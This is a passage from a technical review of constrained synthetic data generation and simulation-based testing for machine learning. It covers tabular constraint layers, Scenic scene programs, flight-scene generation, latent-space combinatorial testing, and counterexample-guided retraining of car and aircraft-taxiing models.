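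Stoian and Giunchiglia's later layer also handles "or" and "not". In one of their examples, x₅ must lie between x₁ and x₄, and if it is greater than x₂, it must also be at least x₃. If x₁ to x₄ are 1, 3, 6 and 9, x₅ can be anywhere from 1 to 3 or from 6 to 9, so the layer moves 4 down to 3 and 5 up to 6. They tested the layer with five generative models on five data sets. The table gives the average share of rows that broke at least one rule, showing the lowest and highest values across the five models.

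| Data set | No layer | Linear layer | Layer with "or" and "not" |
|---|---|---|---|
| URL | 7.3–22.8% | 3.6–8.9% | 0% |
| CCS | 16.9–78.5% | 8.4–55.7% | 0% |
| LCLD | 7.1–70.4% | 2.6–81.9% | 0% |
| Heloc | 44.9–80.6% | 0–26.6% | 0% |
| House | 100% | 2.6–100% | 0% |

The linear layer satisfies every linear rule, so the violations in its column come from rules it cannot express. On LCLD, it raised one model's violation rate from 70.4 to 81.9 percent.

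Stoian and Giunchiglia trained classifiers on the synthetic rows and tested them on real ones. Their layer gave a higher F1 score than no layer in 19 of 20 combinations of model and data set, and a higher score than the linear layer in 13 of 20. Two other accuracy measures showed no significant difference between the two layers, so the richer rules matter more for validity than for accuracy.

Rejecting invalid rows was much worse, lowering F1 in 17 of the 20 cases. When every row was invalid, it produced no data in 24 hours. Only 17 percent of one model's CCS rows were invalid, but rejecting them lowered the F1 score from 0.325 to 0.024, possibly because they included most examples of the rarer class. Rejection keeps the proportions among the valid rows, so a kind of case that the generator usually gets wrong almost disappears from the data.

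In the 2024 study, classifiers benefited more when the layer was present during the generator's training than when it only corrected finished rows. Correcting finished rows left the scores almost unchanged, which is still useful for a developer who cannot retrain the generator. In 29 of 30 cases, the layer added at most 0.03 seconds to the time needed for 1,000 rows. *Deep generative models as an adversarial attack strategy for tabular machine learning* (2024) uses the same layer to keep rows valid while altering them to fool a classifier.

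Several 2026 papers apply constraints to an already trained generator. They use diffusion models, which produce a row of data by starting from random noise and removing it in steps. *Constrained Tabular Diffusion for Finance* moves the row back into the permitted region at each step. *Harpoon* steers the steps with gradients, so one model can be used with different constraints.

*Constraint-Aware Synthetic Tabular Data Generation via Inter-Column Constraint Discovery with LLM Agents* (Zhao, Guan and Liu, 2026) also automates the writing of rules. A language model proposes equations, inequalities and permitted combinations of categories, and a program checks each proposal against every real row. If a rule fails, the language model receives up to 20 counterexamples and can revise the rule up to three times. Another program then repairs the synthetic rows, fixing equations before inequalities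 because the opposite order can reintroduce violations. After the repair, no measured violations of the applicable rules remained. The usefulness of the data for training rose on four of seven data sets and fell by at most 0.042 on the other three.

An exact solver can replace the layer. *Synthetic Neurosymbolic Task Generation with Controlled Constraint Complexity* (Buleshnyi, Zombori and Benedikt, 2026) uses optimizing solvers to find the valid output that differs least from an invalid one. This exact repair outperformed layers that correct a model's output by heuristics. However, on tasks with yes/no outputs, the most accurate model predicted the outputs one after another without being given the rules, and it broke almost none of them. Explicit rules help less when the data are rich enough for a model to learn them.

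Even exact repair changes the distribution. If a generator draws uniformly from the eight assignments of *a*, *b* and *c*, and a solver moves each invalid one to the nearest valid one, breaking ties at random, then the all-true and all-false assignments each have probability 1/4, while the assignment where only *a* is false has probability 1/8.

### Valid rows can still be unrealistic

A common objection to this approach is that rules can guarantee that data are possible, but not that they are likely. The 2024 study offers some support for this objection. Classifiers could tell synthetic rows from real ones nearly as well with the constraint layer as without it. With the layer, no row broke a rule, but the classifiers' average AUC was still between 0.90 and 0.94, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

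Upreti and Belle (2026), in *Generate in the Chart, Not on the Boundary*, identified one cause. A row that satisfies an inequality does so by some margin, and in realistic data that margin must be realistic too. For the rule that a taxi trip must end after it starts, the margin is the trip's duration. Durations are tiny compared with the spread of start times, so a generator can match the start and end times well and still produce many trips that end before they start. The constraint layer then moves the end of each of these trips to the earliest permitted time.

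Upreti and Belle compared real and generated margins using the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for completely separate ones. With the constraint layer, the distance was between 0.57 and 1.00 on four data sets from chemistry and taxi records. In the worst cases, almost every generated row sat on the boundary, yet the usual checks of individual columns did not detect the problem. With this fault, a generator of aircraft encounters could place two aircraft at exactly the same altitude whenever a rule required one to be no lower than the other.

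Their remedy is to generate the margin itself. For a rule b > a, the model produces a and a free number z, and then computes:

> b = a + ln(1 + eᶻ)

The added term is always positive, so every row is valid, and the model can learn the distribution of z like that of any other feature. This reduced the distance to between 0.04 and 0.10.

The problem depends on the ratio of the data's spread to the margin's spread, which developers can calculate before training. Clamping works well when the ratio is small. Of the six data sets from the 2024 study, five had ratios of 4 or less. Generating every margin did worse than clamping on five of the six. A hybrid that chose between the two methods for each variable beat the constraint layer on three data sets and tied on the other three. So far the method covers only linear rules joined by "and".

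These results only partly answer the objection. A developer can make valid data resemble the records much more closely, but the records may differ from the conditions of use.

### Wrong rules and wrong labels

Even the guarantee that data are possible fails if the rules are too loose, and rules that are too strict exclude real inputs. Rules learned from data tend to exclude rare events. In *Control Improvisation with Probabilistic Temporal Specifications* (2015), a lighting controller learns never to switch several appliances at once because this never happens in its training data. Similarly, the generator built by Saha and colleagues never produces a married person under 20 if the training data contain none. They present this as an advantage, although users can override such rules.

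Zhao and colleagues accept a rule if no more than 0.5 percent of the real rows to which it applies break it. For safety-critical data, enforcing such a rule could remove the rare cases that the developer needs. Suppose two altitude sensors disagree in 0.1 percent of flight records because one of them has failed. The rule "the sensors agree" would pass, and the repair program would remove every such failure from the synthetic data. A developer should therefore inspect the real rows that break a rule before accepting it, however few there are.

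Rules also don't usually determine the correct label. In tables like those that Stoian and Giunchiglia generated, the model fills in the label as it does any other column, from patterns in the records. Better classifiers are evidence that the labels are useful on average, but there is no proof that any particular row is labeled correctly.

If a trusted program can compute the answer, as the ACAS Xu table can, the labels are as reliable as that program. But the program may contain errors, as the addition example in Imandra's documentation does. When it reads a plus sign, it should change the variable "status" to show that the second number comes next, but the printed code changes "state" instead. Because the status never changes, the validity rule prevents the program from finishing any addition. This is probably a typing error, but an exact analysis of the code would reproduce it.

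Saha and colleagues need no labels because they test properties that compare a model's outputs. One test changes only a person's gender and checks whether the decision changes. It can expose inconsistent decisions, but a model that gives the same wrong answer both times passes.

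## How formal scene descriptions become labelled images

The rules for a patient record refer to named quantities, such as age or blood pressure, but the individual numbers in an image have no such meanings. SqueezeDet, a neural network that detects cars, takes images of 1,248 by 384 pixels, or about 1.4 million color values. Seshia and colleagues noted that nobody can define an object exactly in terms of pixel values.

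Engineers therefore write the specification one level up, for the scene. It lists the objects, their positions and directions, the weather and the light. A scene s with two cars needs only a dozen or so numbers, and a simulator computes both the image and its label from them:

> image = render(s), label = annotate(s)

The rules apply to the scene description s, so a developer can guarantee that every generated scene obeys them. Whether the image shows what s describes depends on the renderer.

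### Writing a scene as a program

*Scenic* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020) describes a programming language of the same name for writing such specifications. A Scenic program makes random choices as it runs, so it defines a probability distribution over scenes. The choices need structure, because if a program placed 12 cars uniformly at random, some would face sideways and others would overlap.

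One short program produces badly parked cars. In words, it does the following:

1. Put the camera car at a random point on the road, facing the direction of traffic.
2. Pick a random point on the part of the curb that is in the camera's view.
3. Pick an angle between 10 and 20 degrees, to the left or right with equal probability.
4. Put a second car half a meter from the curb at that point, turned by that angle from the direction of the road.

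The order of the instructions need not match the order of the calculations. The second car's position depends on its width, which depends on its model, so Scenic chooses the model first.

Scenic adds three requirements by default: objects must lie inside the mapped area, must not overlap and must be visible from the camera. The program therefore needs no explicit rule against collisions. Programmers can add their own requirements. For example, requiring the camera car to be within the second car's 30-degree field of view produces oncoming traffic.

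As in control improvisation, a soft requirement only has to hold in at least a given share of scenes. Suppose a condition occurs in 10 percent of ordinary draws and the programmer wants it in at least half of the scenes. The sampler in effect flips a coin exactly once per scene. On heads it redraws until the condition holds, and on tails it ignores the condition, so the final share is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1, or 55 percent. If it flipped again after every rejected draw, the share would be only 18 percent.

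Scenic can also describe events over time. The program then produces a starting scene and a rule that chooses each road user's next action, such as braking when a pedestrian comes within a few meters. It can require a condition to hold at every moment or at least once. For example, it can require the camera car to enter an intersection at some point.

### How pruning saves samples

Scenic enforces hard requirements by rejection sampling, which is slow when the requirements are strict and never finishes if they contradict each other. Pruning reduces the waste by calculating in advance which positions cannot lead to a valid scene. Fremont and colleagues use four kinds:

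- **Containment.** A car 2 meters wide must have its center at least 1 meter from the road's edge. On a straight road 10 meters wide, this rules out 20 percent of the positions.
- **Orientation.** If the program requires two cars within 30 meters of each other to travel at right angles, only stretches of road within 30 meters of a suitable crossing road remain.
- **Size.** If several cars must stand side by side, a road too narrow for all of them remains only where another road is close enough to hold some of them.
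- **Reachability.** A car that must reach an intersection within 10 seconds, at no more than 15 meters per second, has to start within 150 meters of it.

Pruning removes only positions that would have led to rejection, so it leaves the distribution of accepted scenes unchanged. In some experiments, it cut the number of draws by a factor of three or more. Every reasonable program that Fremont and colleagues tried needed at most several hundred draws per scene, which took a few seconds. Rejecting a still scene wastes little computing time because no image exists yet. With moving traffic, a violation may appear only partway through a simulation, and the computing time up to that point is lost.

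### Labels by construction

People normally label recorded images by hand. A simulator already stores the position and size of every object, so a program can calculate the label. For a bounding box, the rectangle around an object in the image, it projects the object's corners onto the image. A point x meters to the right of the camera's axis and z meters ahead appears at the horizontal pixel position

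> u = u₀ + f · x / z

where u₀ is the center of the image and f is the camera's focal length in pixels. If f is 1,000, a car 1.8 meters wide and 20 meters ahead is 90 pixels wide.

The same calculation works in conditions that make hand labeling difficult. According to *Synthetic Data for Robust Runway Detection* (2025), flight simulators provide precise labels for runways at night or in snow or fog, although detectors trained only on simulated images usually perform worse on real ones.

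Labels computed from the scene description match the scene exactly but can be wrong about the image. The projection formula gives the same box for a car in plain view and for one hidden behind a truck. The visibility test in the 2020 version of Scenic considers only distance and viewing angle, so a completely hidden car can pass it. Some simulators can output a segmentation image, which records the object shown at each pixel. A box drawn around the car's pixels in this image covers only the visible part of the car.

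### The car-detection experiments

Fremont and colleagues rendered their scenes in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. A plug-in placed cars of 13 models on the game's streets and set the time of day and one of 14 weather types. They then trained SqueezeDet on the images.

The first experiment used Scenic to test a model under chosen conditions. The training set had 4,000 images, 1,000 each with one, two, three and four cars. On 200 new images from the same programs, precision was 83.1 percent and recall 92.6 percent. Precision was 85.7 percent in scenes set at noon in sunshine, but 72.8 percent in scenes set at midnight in rain. Recall barely changed, so the drop in precision came from more false detections, with little change in the share of cars missed.

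The second experiment added a rare and difficult case, in which one car partly hides another, to an existing data set called "Driving in the Matrix". That data set consists of screenshots taken while the game's own software drove around at random. The researchers trained on 5,000 of these images, then replaced 250 of them with Scenic images of the rare case. The table shows percentages averaged over eight training runs, on two test sets of 200 images each.

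| Training images | Matrix test: precision | Matrix test: recall | Overlap test: precision | Overlap test: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 Matrix | 72.9 ± 3.7 | 37.1 ± 2.1 | 62.8 ± 6.1 | 65.7 ± 4.0 |
| 4,750 Matrix, 250 overlap | 73.1 ± 2.3 | 37.0 ± 1.6 | 68.9 ± 3.2 | 67.3 ± 2.4 |

Precision on overlapping cars rose by about six points, with no loss on the ordinary images. If the ± figures are standard deviations, that gain is about 2.5 standard errors and probably real, while the gain in recall could be due to chance. The overlap images for training and testing came from the same program and game, so the experiment doesn't show how much the training would improve detection of overlapping cars in real images.

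The third experiment started from a single failure, an image of one car in which the model detected three. Fremont and colleagues wrote programs that each varied some features of the scene and kept the rest fixed, then generated 150 images from each program. Precision was 80.3 percent when the car's model and color varied but only 50.5 percent when the background varied, so the background contributed little to the failure. Further variations suggested that the failure came from the car's closeness to the camera and its angle. They then replaced 400 of the 4,000 training images and tested on 400 images of the original kind.

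| Replacement images | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.9% | 92.7% |
| Cropped, flipped and blurred copies of the failed image | 78.7% | 92.1% |
| Cars close to the camera | 87.4% | 91.6% |
| Cars close to the camera at a shallow angle | 84.0% | 92.1% |

The broader description worked better than the narrower one. Fremont and colleagues suggest that the narrower one may have led to overfitting. The copies are a weak comparison because 400 variants of one picture add little variety. Recall also fell slightly in every case, so a developer who cares more about missed cars than false alarms might not accept the trade-off.

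### Generating flight scenes from an ODD model

A Scenic program usually describes one kind of situation, but an aviation developer has to cover a whole ODD. Researchers at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) therefore derive scenes from a model of the ODD. *From Operational Scenarios to Synthetic Data* (Gupta, Durak and colleagues, 2022) applies this approach to airborne AI systems.

In *From Operational Design Domain to Runtime Monitoring of AI-based Aviation Systems*, Torens, Gupta and colleagues describe the modeling tool. An expert draws a tree with branches for the environment, fixed objects and moving objects, and gives each leaf a permitted range. Rainfall, for example, ranges from none to a cloudburst. Selecting narrower ranges within this tree defines the ODD of one machine learning component. For a detector of other aircraft, the researchers chose altitudes of 10,000 to 15,000 feet,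 speeds of 300 to 430 miles per hour, and pitch and roll within 10 degrees of level. A program sampled values from the model, and the open-source simulator FlightGear rendered the training images.

The tool can also export the ODD as a file that another program converts into a runtime monitor. The monitor checks whether recorded flight data stays within the ODD's limits, which matters because the detector was trained only on images from within them. Torens and colleagues plan to use the monitor in flight as well.

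The scenes can be independent or part of a sequence. In *Scenario-Based Synthetic Data Generation for an AI-based System Using a Flight Simulator*, Sprockhoff, Gupta and colleagues (2024) generate both separate aircraft images and images from simulated encounters that resemble collision avoidance. In *Automated Scenario Generation from Operational Design Domain Model for Testing AI-Based Systems*, Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2024) generate 1,800 near mid-air collisions from an ODD model, run them in FlightGear and check the logged ACAS X advisories against requirements. *Assurance Strategies for Safe AI Operation* (Torens and Gupta, 2025) describes ongoing research that aims to generate scenarios at the edges of the ODD as well as inside it, and to render rain, snow, fog and daylight with a game engine.

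### Filling an altitude gap

In *Filling the Gaps* (2024), Rüter, Maienschein and colleagues, also at DLR, tested whether synthetic images can fill a gap in an ODD. Their model detects people on the ground so that a drone can check whether a landing site is clear. The ODD covered altitudes of 4 to 103 meters, but they trained the model only on real images from below 70 meters and kept 588 real images from higher up for testing. Average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall, was 0.56 on test images from below 70 meters and 0.27 on those from above.

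They then filled the gap in three ways, which correspond to EASA's three classes of synthetic data. They shrank and combined the low-altitude photographs, pasted cut-out people onto other aerial photographs, and rendered virtual people in a game engine. The table gives average precision on the high-altitude test images by the ratio of added images to the 1,154 real training images.

| Added images | 10% | 25% | 50% | 100% | 150% |
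|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Shrunken photographs | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.44 |
| Pasted people | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| Rendered scenes | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.25 |

The rendered scenes had the right altitude and camera angle but barely helped. The shrunken photographs had an advantage because they showed the same grassy park as the test images. The order changed when Rüter and colleagues trained on each kind of synthetic image alone and tested on 60 images from a different collection. Models trained on images with pasted people scored 0.30, compared with 0.26 for rendered scenes, 0.15 for shrunken photographs and only 0.05 for the real low-altitude images. Shrinking a photograph can change only the apparent altitude, so it can't add snow or show another country.

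Some of the difficulties came from missing rules in the scene description. Automatic placement put people on top of trees, and virtual people on slopes fell over. Requiring everyone to stand on open ground would prevent the first error, much as Scenic keeps cars on the road, but it would require a map of the open ground. Rüter and colleagues noted that marking permitted areas in every background photograph would take far more manual work. For the rendered scenes, they removed most trees and water because hidden people had caused labeling problems in earlier work. This made the labels more reliable but left few people under or beside trees in the images.

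### Letting requirements choose the images

Covering an ODD evenly spends as many images on easy conditions as on difficult ones. Moustafa, Bieshaar and colleagues, in *A Concept for Requirements-Driven Identification and Mitigation of Dataset Gaps*, propose using performance requirements to decide what to generate. They divide the ODD into subgroups, such as pedestrians at dusk in rain. If s is the model's performance in subgroup o, the requirement is

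> P(s ≥ τ | o) ≥ 1 − α

where τ is the minimum acceptable performance and 1 − α is the required confidence.

In the first of the method's two stages, the developer generates test images for combinations of conditions and estimates performance in each subgroup, using higher-order combinations only where they are needed for safety. If the results do not meet the requirement, the cause can be a data gap (too few test images for a reliable estimate) or a confirmed performance gap. In the second stage, the developer generates training images for the confirmed gaps, mixes them with real images, retrains the model and repeats the process.

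Suppose the requirement is 95 percent confidence that the model detects at least 95 percent of pedestrians in a subgroup. If it detects all of 20 test pedestrians, the probability that it meets the target is only about 66 percent, assuming every detection rate was equally likely beforehand. This is a data gap, and a total of 58 detections without a miss would close it. If the model instead misses 10 of the 20, the performance gap is clear and the subgroup needs training images.

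Synthetic test images make it harder to diagnose why a model fails. A model may fail on rendered rain because its training data contained too little rain, which calls for more training images, or because the rendered rain looks wrong, which calls for a better renderer. Moustafa and colleagues intend to examine differences in appearance between rendered and real images, but their paper presents a concept and reports no experiments.

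### Combinations inside a generative model

Dola, McDaniel and colleagues (2024) developed a method for varying features nobody has listed, using a variational autoencoder, which is a pair of neural networks trained together. The encoder compresses an image into a short list of numbers, called latent variables, and the decoder turns the list back into an image. Training pushes the latent variables toward a standard normal distribution, so decoding random draws from that distribution gives new images.

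The tool CIT4DNN divides each latent variable into intervals of equal probability and applies three-way combinatorial testing to the intervals. For handwritten digits, it used nine variables with 20 intervals each. These form 84 triples of variables with 8,000 interval combinations each, or 672,000 in total. The tool used 14,658 images to cover every combination possible in the central 99 percent of the distribution.

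To reach rare inputs, the tool uses the distance from the center of the latent space. With nine variables, most draws are about 3 units from the center, and much smaller or larger distances are rare. The developer chooses a range of probabilities, which the tool converts into minimum and maximum distances. If a sampled point falls outside them, a solver finds another point in the same intervals. In an example with two variables, the first must lie between −0.674 and 0, the second between 0.674 and 3.255, and the distance between 2.898 and 3.255. Writing a and b for the squares of the two variables turns the curved boundary into simple inequalities:

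> 0 < a ≤ 0.454, 0.454 ≤ b ≤ 10.6, 8.4 ≤ a + b ≤ 10.6

The solver returns a = 0.04 and b = 9, which gives the point (−0.2, 3).

The decoded images have no labels, so Dola and colleagues counted a fault whenever two models trained for the same task disagreed. For the two tasks that predict an angle, the outputs also had to have opposite signs and differ by more than 5 percent of the output range. The table shows the share of generated images with a fault, calculated from their counts. "Rare" means the part of the distribution between 99.99 and 99.9999 percent.

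| Data set | Central 99 percent | Rare |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 5.2% | 19.6% |
| Clothing (FashionMNIST) | 24.4% | 27.0% |
| Digits in street scenes (SVHN) | 18.6% | 24.6% |
| Runway images (TaxiNet) | 12.9% | 17.0% |
| Simulated driving (Udacity) | 6.0% | 6.0% |

Random sampling seldom reaches the rare region. For digits, it drew 1.5 billion points in an hour and covered 88 percent of the combinations, while CIT4DNN covered all of them with about 16,100 images in 74 seconds. On ordinary digits, SINVAD, an earlier tool that searches a latent space for failures, found 842 faults in five hours, and one set of CIT4DNN images found 671. Rearranging the columns of the combination table gave a second set, and the two sets together found 1,339 faults in 50 seconds. On rare inputs, CIT4DNN found more than 50 times as many faults as SINVAD on all three data sets compared.

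The counted faults are not proven errors. Two models can make the same mistake, which the method misses, or disagree about an image that has no right answer, such as a scrawl halfway between a 4 and a 9. Dola and colleagues measured realism only for images from the central 99 percent, and they expect images far enough from the center to stop resembling the training data. Some of the extra faults among rare inputs may therefore come from unrecognizable images. The coverage guarantee applies to intervals of latent variables that may have no meaning for an engineer, so full coverage doesn't show that the images include, say, a wet runway at dusk.

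### Generative models in place of the programmer or the renderer

In 2020, Fremont and colleagues suggested writing programs automatically to reduce the work that Scenic requires. A language model can now draft a scenario program from ordinary text, such as a crash report. Scenic rejects drafts that define a property twice or contain circular dependencies, and its sampler enforces every requirement in the program. But neither check compares the program with the report, so if the report describes a car turning left across traffic and the program makes it turn right, every scene will be valid but none will show the crash. Reports also leave out details such as exact speeds, which the language model has to fill in. A person should therefore compare the program and a few rendered scenes with the original text.

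Replacing the renderer with a diffusion model weakens the guarantee further. A conventional renderer draws the objects in the scene at their stored positions. A diffusion model produces an image that its training makes likely for a given prompt, but the image may not contain exactly what the prompt describes, so a prompt for three pedestrians can produce an image with four.

Missaoui, Gerasimou and Matragkas (2023), in *Semantic Data Augmentation for Deep Learning Testing using Generative AI*, used the diffusion model Stable Diffusion to replace the main object in a photograph. In one example, a program outlined a dog wearing sunglasses in the back seat of a car, and they prompted the model to replace it with a panda. They took the label from the prompt. They then scored how well each image matched its text using CLIP, a neural network, and discarded images below a threshold. This filter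 kept 58 percent of 2,750 animal images and 98 percent of 1,260 leaf images. They report that it kept 21 percent of the small, low-resolution images for the CIFAR-10 data set, although the 226 images kept would be 13 percent of the 1,800 they list as generated.

The pass rate depends heavily on the filter. On the animal images, one measure of similarity to the original photograph accepted 92 percent and another accepted 49 percent. CLIP suits the problem better because it compares the image with the prompt, but it is also a trained model and makes errors. Suppose 5 percent of generated images contradict their labels, and a filter removes 80 percent of those along with 10 percent of the correct ones. About 1.2 percent of the remaining images would still have wrong labels. A perfect detector would then appear to fail on about 1.2 percent of the test set, so the set could not be used to check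 a required failure rate of 0.1 percent.

Models that generate video must also keep the image consistent with the description in every frame. A pedestrian can fade out halfway across the road while the label still marks a person there.

Developers can estimate the rate of wrong labels by having people inspect a random sample. If they find no errors in 299 images, the rate is below 1 percent with 95 percent confidence. Showing that it is below 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 images without an error. A new generator or a new kind of scene requires a new sample.

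## Counterexamples found by searching a simulator

Engineers can search for scenes on which a particular model gives the wrong output, rather than generating scenes without regard to the model. Such a scene is called a semantic counterexample if it is realistic and described by meaningful quantities, such as the position of a car or the time of day.

An adversarial example, by contrast, is usually an existing image with its pixels slightly changed. The attacker looks for the smallest change δ that makes the classifier F give a chosen wrong label t:

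> minimize the size of δ, subject to F(x + δ) = t

The change can be too small for a person to notice, and ordinary weather or traffic would rarely produce it. *Semantic Adversarial Deep Learning* (2018) therefore recommends prioritizing changes that arise naturally in the application, though it accepts that arbitrary pixel changes matter for security.

The term "semantic adversarial example" is not used consistently. Hosseini and Poovendran (2018), in *Semantic Adversarial Examples*, apply it to photographs whose hue and saturation they shifted at random. A standard classifier recognized only 5.7 percent of these images. The objects keep their shapes, but most of the images are not realistic, since a camera would seldom record a purple frog. Pixel attacks and scene searches can also use the same algorithms. *Analyzing and Improving Neural Networks by Generating Semantic Counterexamples through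 Differentiable Rendering* (2019) uses a renderer that calculates how each scene parameter affects the image, which lets standard pixel attacks search over scenes.

### Retraining a car detector on its failures

Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues (2018), in *Counterexample-Guided Data Augmentation*, turned this kind of search into a source of training data for SqueezeDet. Their procedure is a loop:

1. A sampler picks a point in a 14-dimensional space. The point determines the background, one to three cars and their positions, and the picture's brightness, sharpness, contrast and color.
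2. A generator pastes the cars onto the background at the right scale and computes their bounding boxes. It has 35 backgrounds and 36 car models.
3. The detector processes the image. If its precision or recall is below 0.75, the image is a counterexample.
4. The program saves the image for training and records its features in an error table.
5. When there are enough counterexamples, the researchers add them to the training set and retrain the detector.

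Each image contains at most three cars, so missing even one lowers recall to 0.67 or less and counts as a failure. A single false detection doesn't always count as a failure, because a detector that finds all three cars and one that isn't there has a precision of exactly 0.75, which passes.

Dreossi and colleagues compared several samplers. Uniform sampling draws each point independently and can leave clusters and holes. A Halton sequence is a fixed list of points that fills the space more evenly. In one dimension it can begin 1/2, 1/4, 3/4, 1/8, 5/8, so each new point falls in a gap left by earlier ones. Cross-entropy sampling draws a batch, shifts the sampling distribution toward the points that came closest to failure, and draws again. They also tried uniform sampling with a minimum distance between counterexamples.

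The original detector, trained on 1,500 generated images, had a precision and recall of about 98 percent on 750 others. Each sampler nevertheless found 1,500 counterexamples, of which half went into the training set and half into test sets. For comparison, the researchers tried ordinary augmentation, which cropped, flipped and blurred existing training images. The table gives precision and recall in percent on two test sets of counterexamples.

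| Added training images | Mixed counterexamples | Cross-entropy counterexamples |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.1 / 76.3 | 37.2 / 48.7 |
| Ordinary augmentation | 69.9 / 81.4 | 39.2 / 51.2 |
| Uniform counterexamples | 77.0 / 88.2 | 58.9 / 72.4 |
| Halton counterexamples | 79.8 / 88.3 | 56.4 / 66.9 |
| Cross-entropy counterexamples | 78.4 / 78.7 | 61.4 / 70.1 |
| Uniform, with minimum distance | 76.7 / 88.2 | 60.6 / 72.0 |

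Counterexamples clearly beat ordinary augmentation here, but the comparison favors them. The original detector failed on every test image, so almost any other detector would probably do somewhat better. The counterexamples also added new scenes to the training set, while ordinary augmentation only altered old ones. Adding 750 new scenes chosen at random would have separated the benefit of new scenes from the benefit of choosing scenes on which the detector fails, but the study did not test this.

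Dreossi and colleagues used the same generator for all training and test images so that differences between data sources would not affect the comparison. As in the Scenic experiments, the gains may not carry over to real photographs.

They also repeated the loop. The next table follows the best detector from each round, again with precision and recall in percent.

| Detector | Original test set | Round 1 failures | Round 2 failures | Round 3 failures |
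|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.5 / 98.4 | 69.6 / 79.8 | | |
| After round 1 | 98.8 / 99.1 | 82.0 / 92.2 | 59.2 / 84.1 | |
| After round 2 | 99.0 / 99.4 | 86.5 / 93.4 | 82.2 / 91.9 | 53.1 / 70.2 |
| After round 3 | 99.7 / 99.7 | 83.8 / 91.2 | 81.0 / 90.4 | 87.9 / 94.7 |

Accuracy on the original test set rose in every round, although the third round slightly reduced accuracy on earlier failures. The search took about 6 hours in the first round, 14 in the second and 26 in the third, and the researchers stopped the fourth after more than 50. They treat this growing difficulty as an informal measure of assurance. With uniform sampling, the time per counterexample is roughly inversely proportional to the failure rate, so the measure is reasonable, but only for scenes the generator can produce.

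### Finding what failures have in common

An error table has one row for each counterexample and one column for each feature. For features with a natural order, such as brightness, Dreossi and colleagues used principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which the counterexamples vary most. For the others, such as car model, they looked for the combinations that occurred most often. In a set of 500 counterexamples, one recurring combination was a white car seen from behind on a forest road, with the other cars facing the camera.

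The forest combination appeared only 13 times, and that count means little without knowing how often the combination appeared among successes. Dreossi and colleagues interpret the principal component in two incompatible ways. In their general explanation, they treat a small weight as a sign of weakness, because the failures cluster around particular values of that feature. In their experiments, they treat large weights, such as 0.74 for the first car's sideways position, as signs of weakness. Comparing failures with successes would show which features matter.

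Even so, the tables made the search more efficient. With the sampler restricted to the features identified in the table, 10,000 attempts yielded 329 counterexamples, compared with 103 for uniform sampling and 287 for Halton sampling. Retraining on 250 of the new images gave a precision of 76.6 percent and a recall of 88.1 percent on the mixed test set, about the same as retraining on 750 counterexamples from uniform sampling.

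### Scoring how nearly a run breaks a rule

A detector's mistake may not endanger anyone. A car that fails to detect a vehicle parked far from its path may still drive safely. *A Formalization of Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) describes a stricter definition, under which an input counts as adversarial only if it makes the whole system violate its specification.

*Semantic Adversarial Deep Learning* describes how to focus the search on classifier errors that can affect safety. Its example is an emergency braking system that must always stay at least 2 meters from an obstacle. An analyzer first assumes that the camera's classifier is always right, then that it is always wrong. The analyzer searches for images that the classifier gets wrong only in environments that are safe under the first assumption and unsafe under the second, because there the classifier's errors can determine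 whether the system is safe.

Requirements like this one concern a whole run, so engineers write them in temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic. A program can then calculate a score ρ for each run. A positive score means that the run satisfies the requirement, a negative one means that it violates it, and the size gives the margin. (The literature calls this score robustness, but it is different from local robustness.) The program builds the score from simple rules:

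> "x is at most c": ρ = c − x
>
> "A and B": ρ = the lower of the two scores
>
> "not A": ρ = minus the score of A
>
> "always A": ρ = the lowest score of A at any time in the window
>
> "eventually A": ρ = the highest score of A at any time in the window

*Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) illustrates this with a simulated car that must not exceed a speed of 120 in its first 20 seconds. The score is 120 minus the highest speed in that time. Each test sets the throttle at seven moments and the brake at three. Full throttle at the first three moments, with no braking, produces a score of +0.42, a near miss. Full throttle throughout produces −0.21, a counterexample.

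The score shows that the first test nearly failed, while a yes-or-no result would show only that it passed. An optimizer can use the score to choose the next test, and repeat this until the score is negative or its budget runs out. This works less well when the score changes in jumps. For requirements about which gear the car is in, the score can stay at 0.5 over many tests, which gives the optimizer no guidance on what to try next.

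An optimizer that stops at the first failure supplies only one training example. Maqbool and Roßmann (2023), in *Finding Needles in Haystack*, instead learned a distribution of dangerous scenarios in which another vehicle cuts in from the left. They gave every scenario with a time to collision below one second the same top score, so the optimizer did not favor the worst one. After 64 initial simulations and six batches of ten, they fitted a mixture of bell curves to the region where their model predicted danger. They could then sample as many candidate scenarios as they needed from the mixture.

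### An aircraft that strays from the centerline

VerifAI, a toolkit from Berkeley, combines these techniques. The user describes the possible scenes, often with Scenic, and writes a temporal-logic requirement. VerifAI samples scenes, runs them in a simulator, scores each run and stores the failures in an error table. Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues (*VERIFAI*, 2019) used it to test a simulated car that had to steer around a broken-down vehicle behind traffic cones. Through the search, they found that the car's neural network missed the cones when the vehicle behind them was orange, so the car changed lanes too late and crashed.

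*Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (Fremont, Chiu et al., 2020) applies VerifAI to TaxiNet, an experimental system from Boeing. A neural network estimates the aircraft's position and heading from a camera on the right wing, and a conventional controller steers the aircraft along the runway's centerline. The Berkeley researchers did not know which images Boeing had used for training, so they could not target known gaps in the training data.

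They varied the aircraft's starting position and angle, the clouds, the rain and the time of day, and simulated 30 seconds of taxiing for each combination. Because the aircraft could start up to 8 meters from the centerline, the requirement gave it ten seconds to come within 1.5 meters, after which it had to stay there. The score simplifies to:

> ρ = 1.5 m − the largest distance from the centerline after the first 10 seconds

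Random sampling was enough to find failures, and the effort went into explaining them. In more than 4,000 randomly chosen runs, the aircraft met the requirement only 55 percent of the time and left the runway in 9.1 percent of runs. Plotting the score against each parameter showed that the aircraft performed poorly in the early morning, when the light was dim. It also performed poorly 1,350 to 1,500 meters along the runway, where a second runway crosses it and interrupts the markings. The aircraft strayed about 30 meters from the centerline there.

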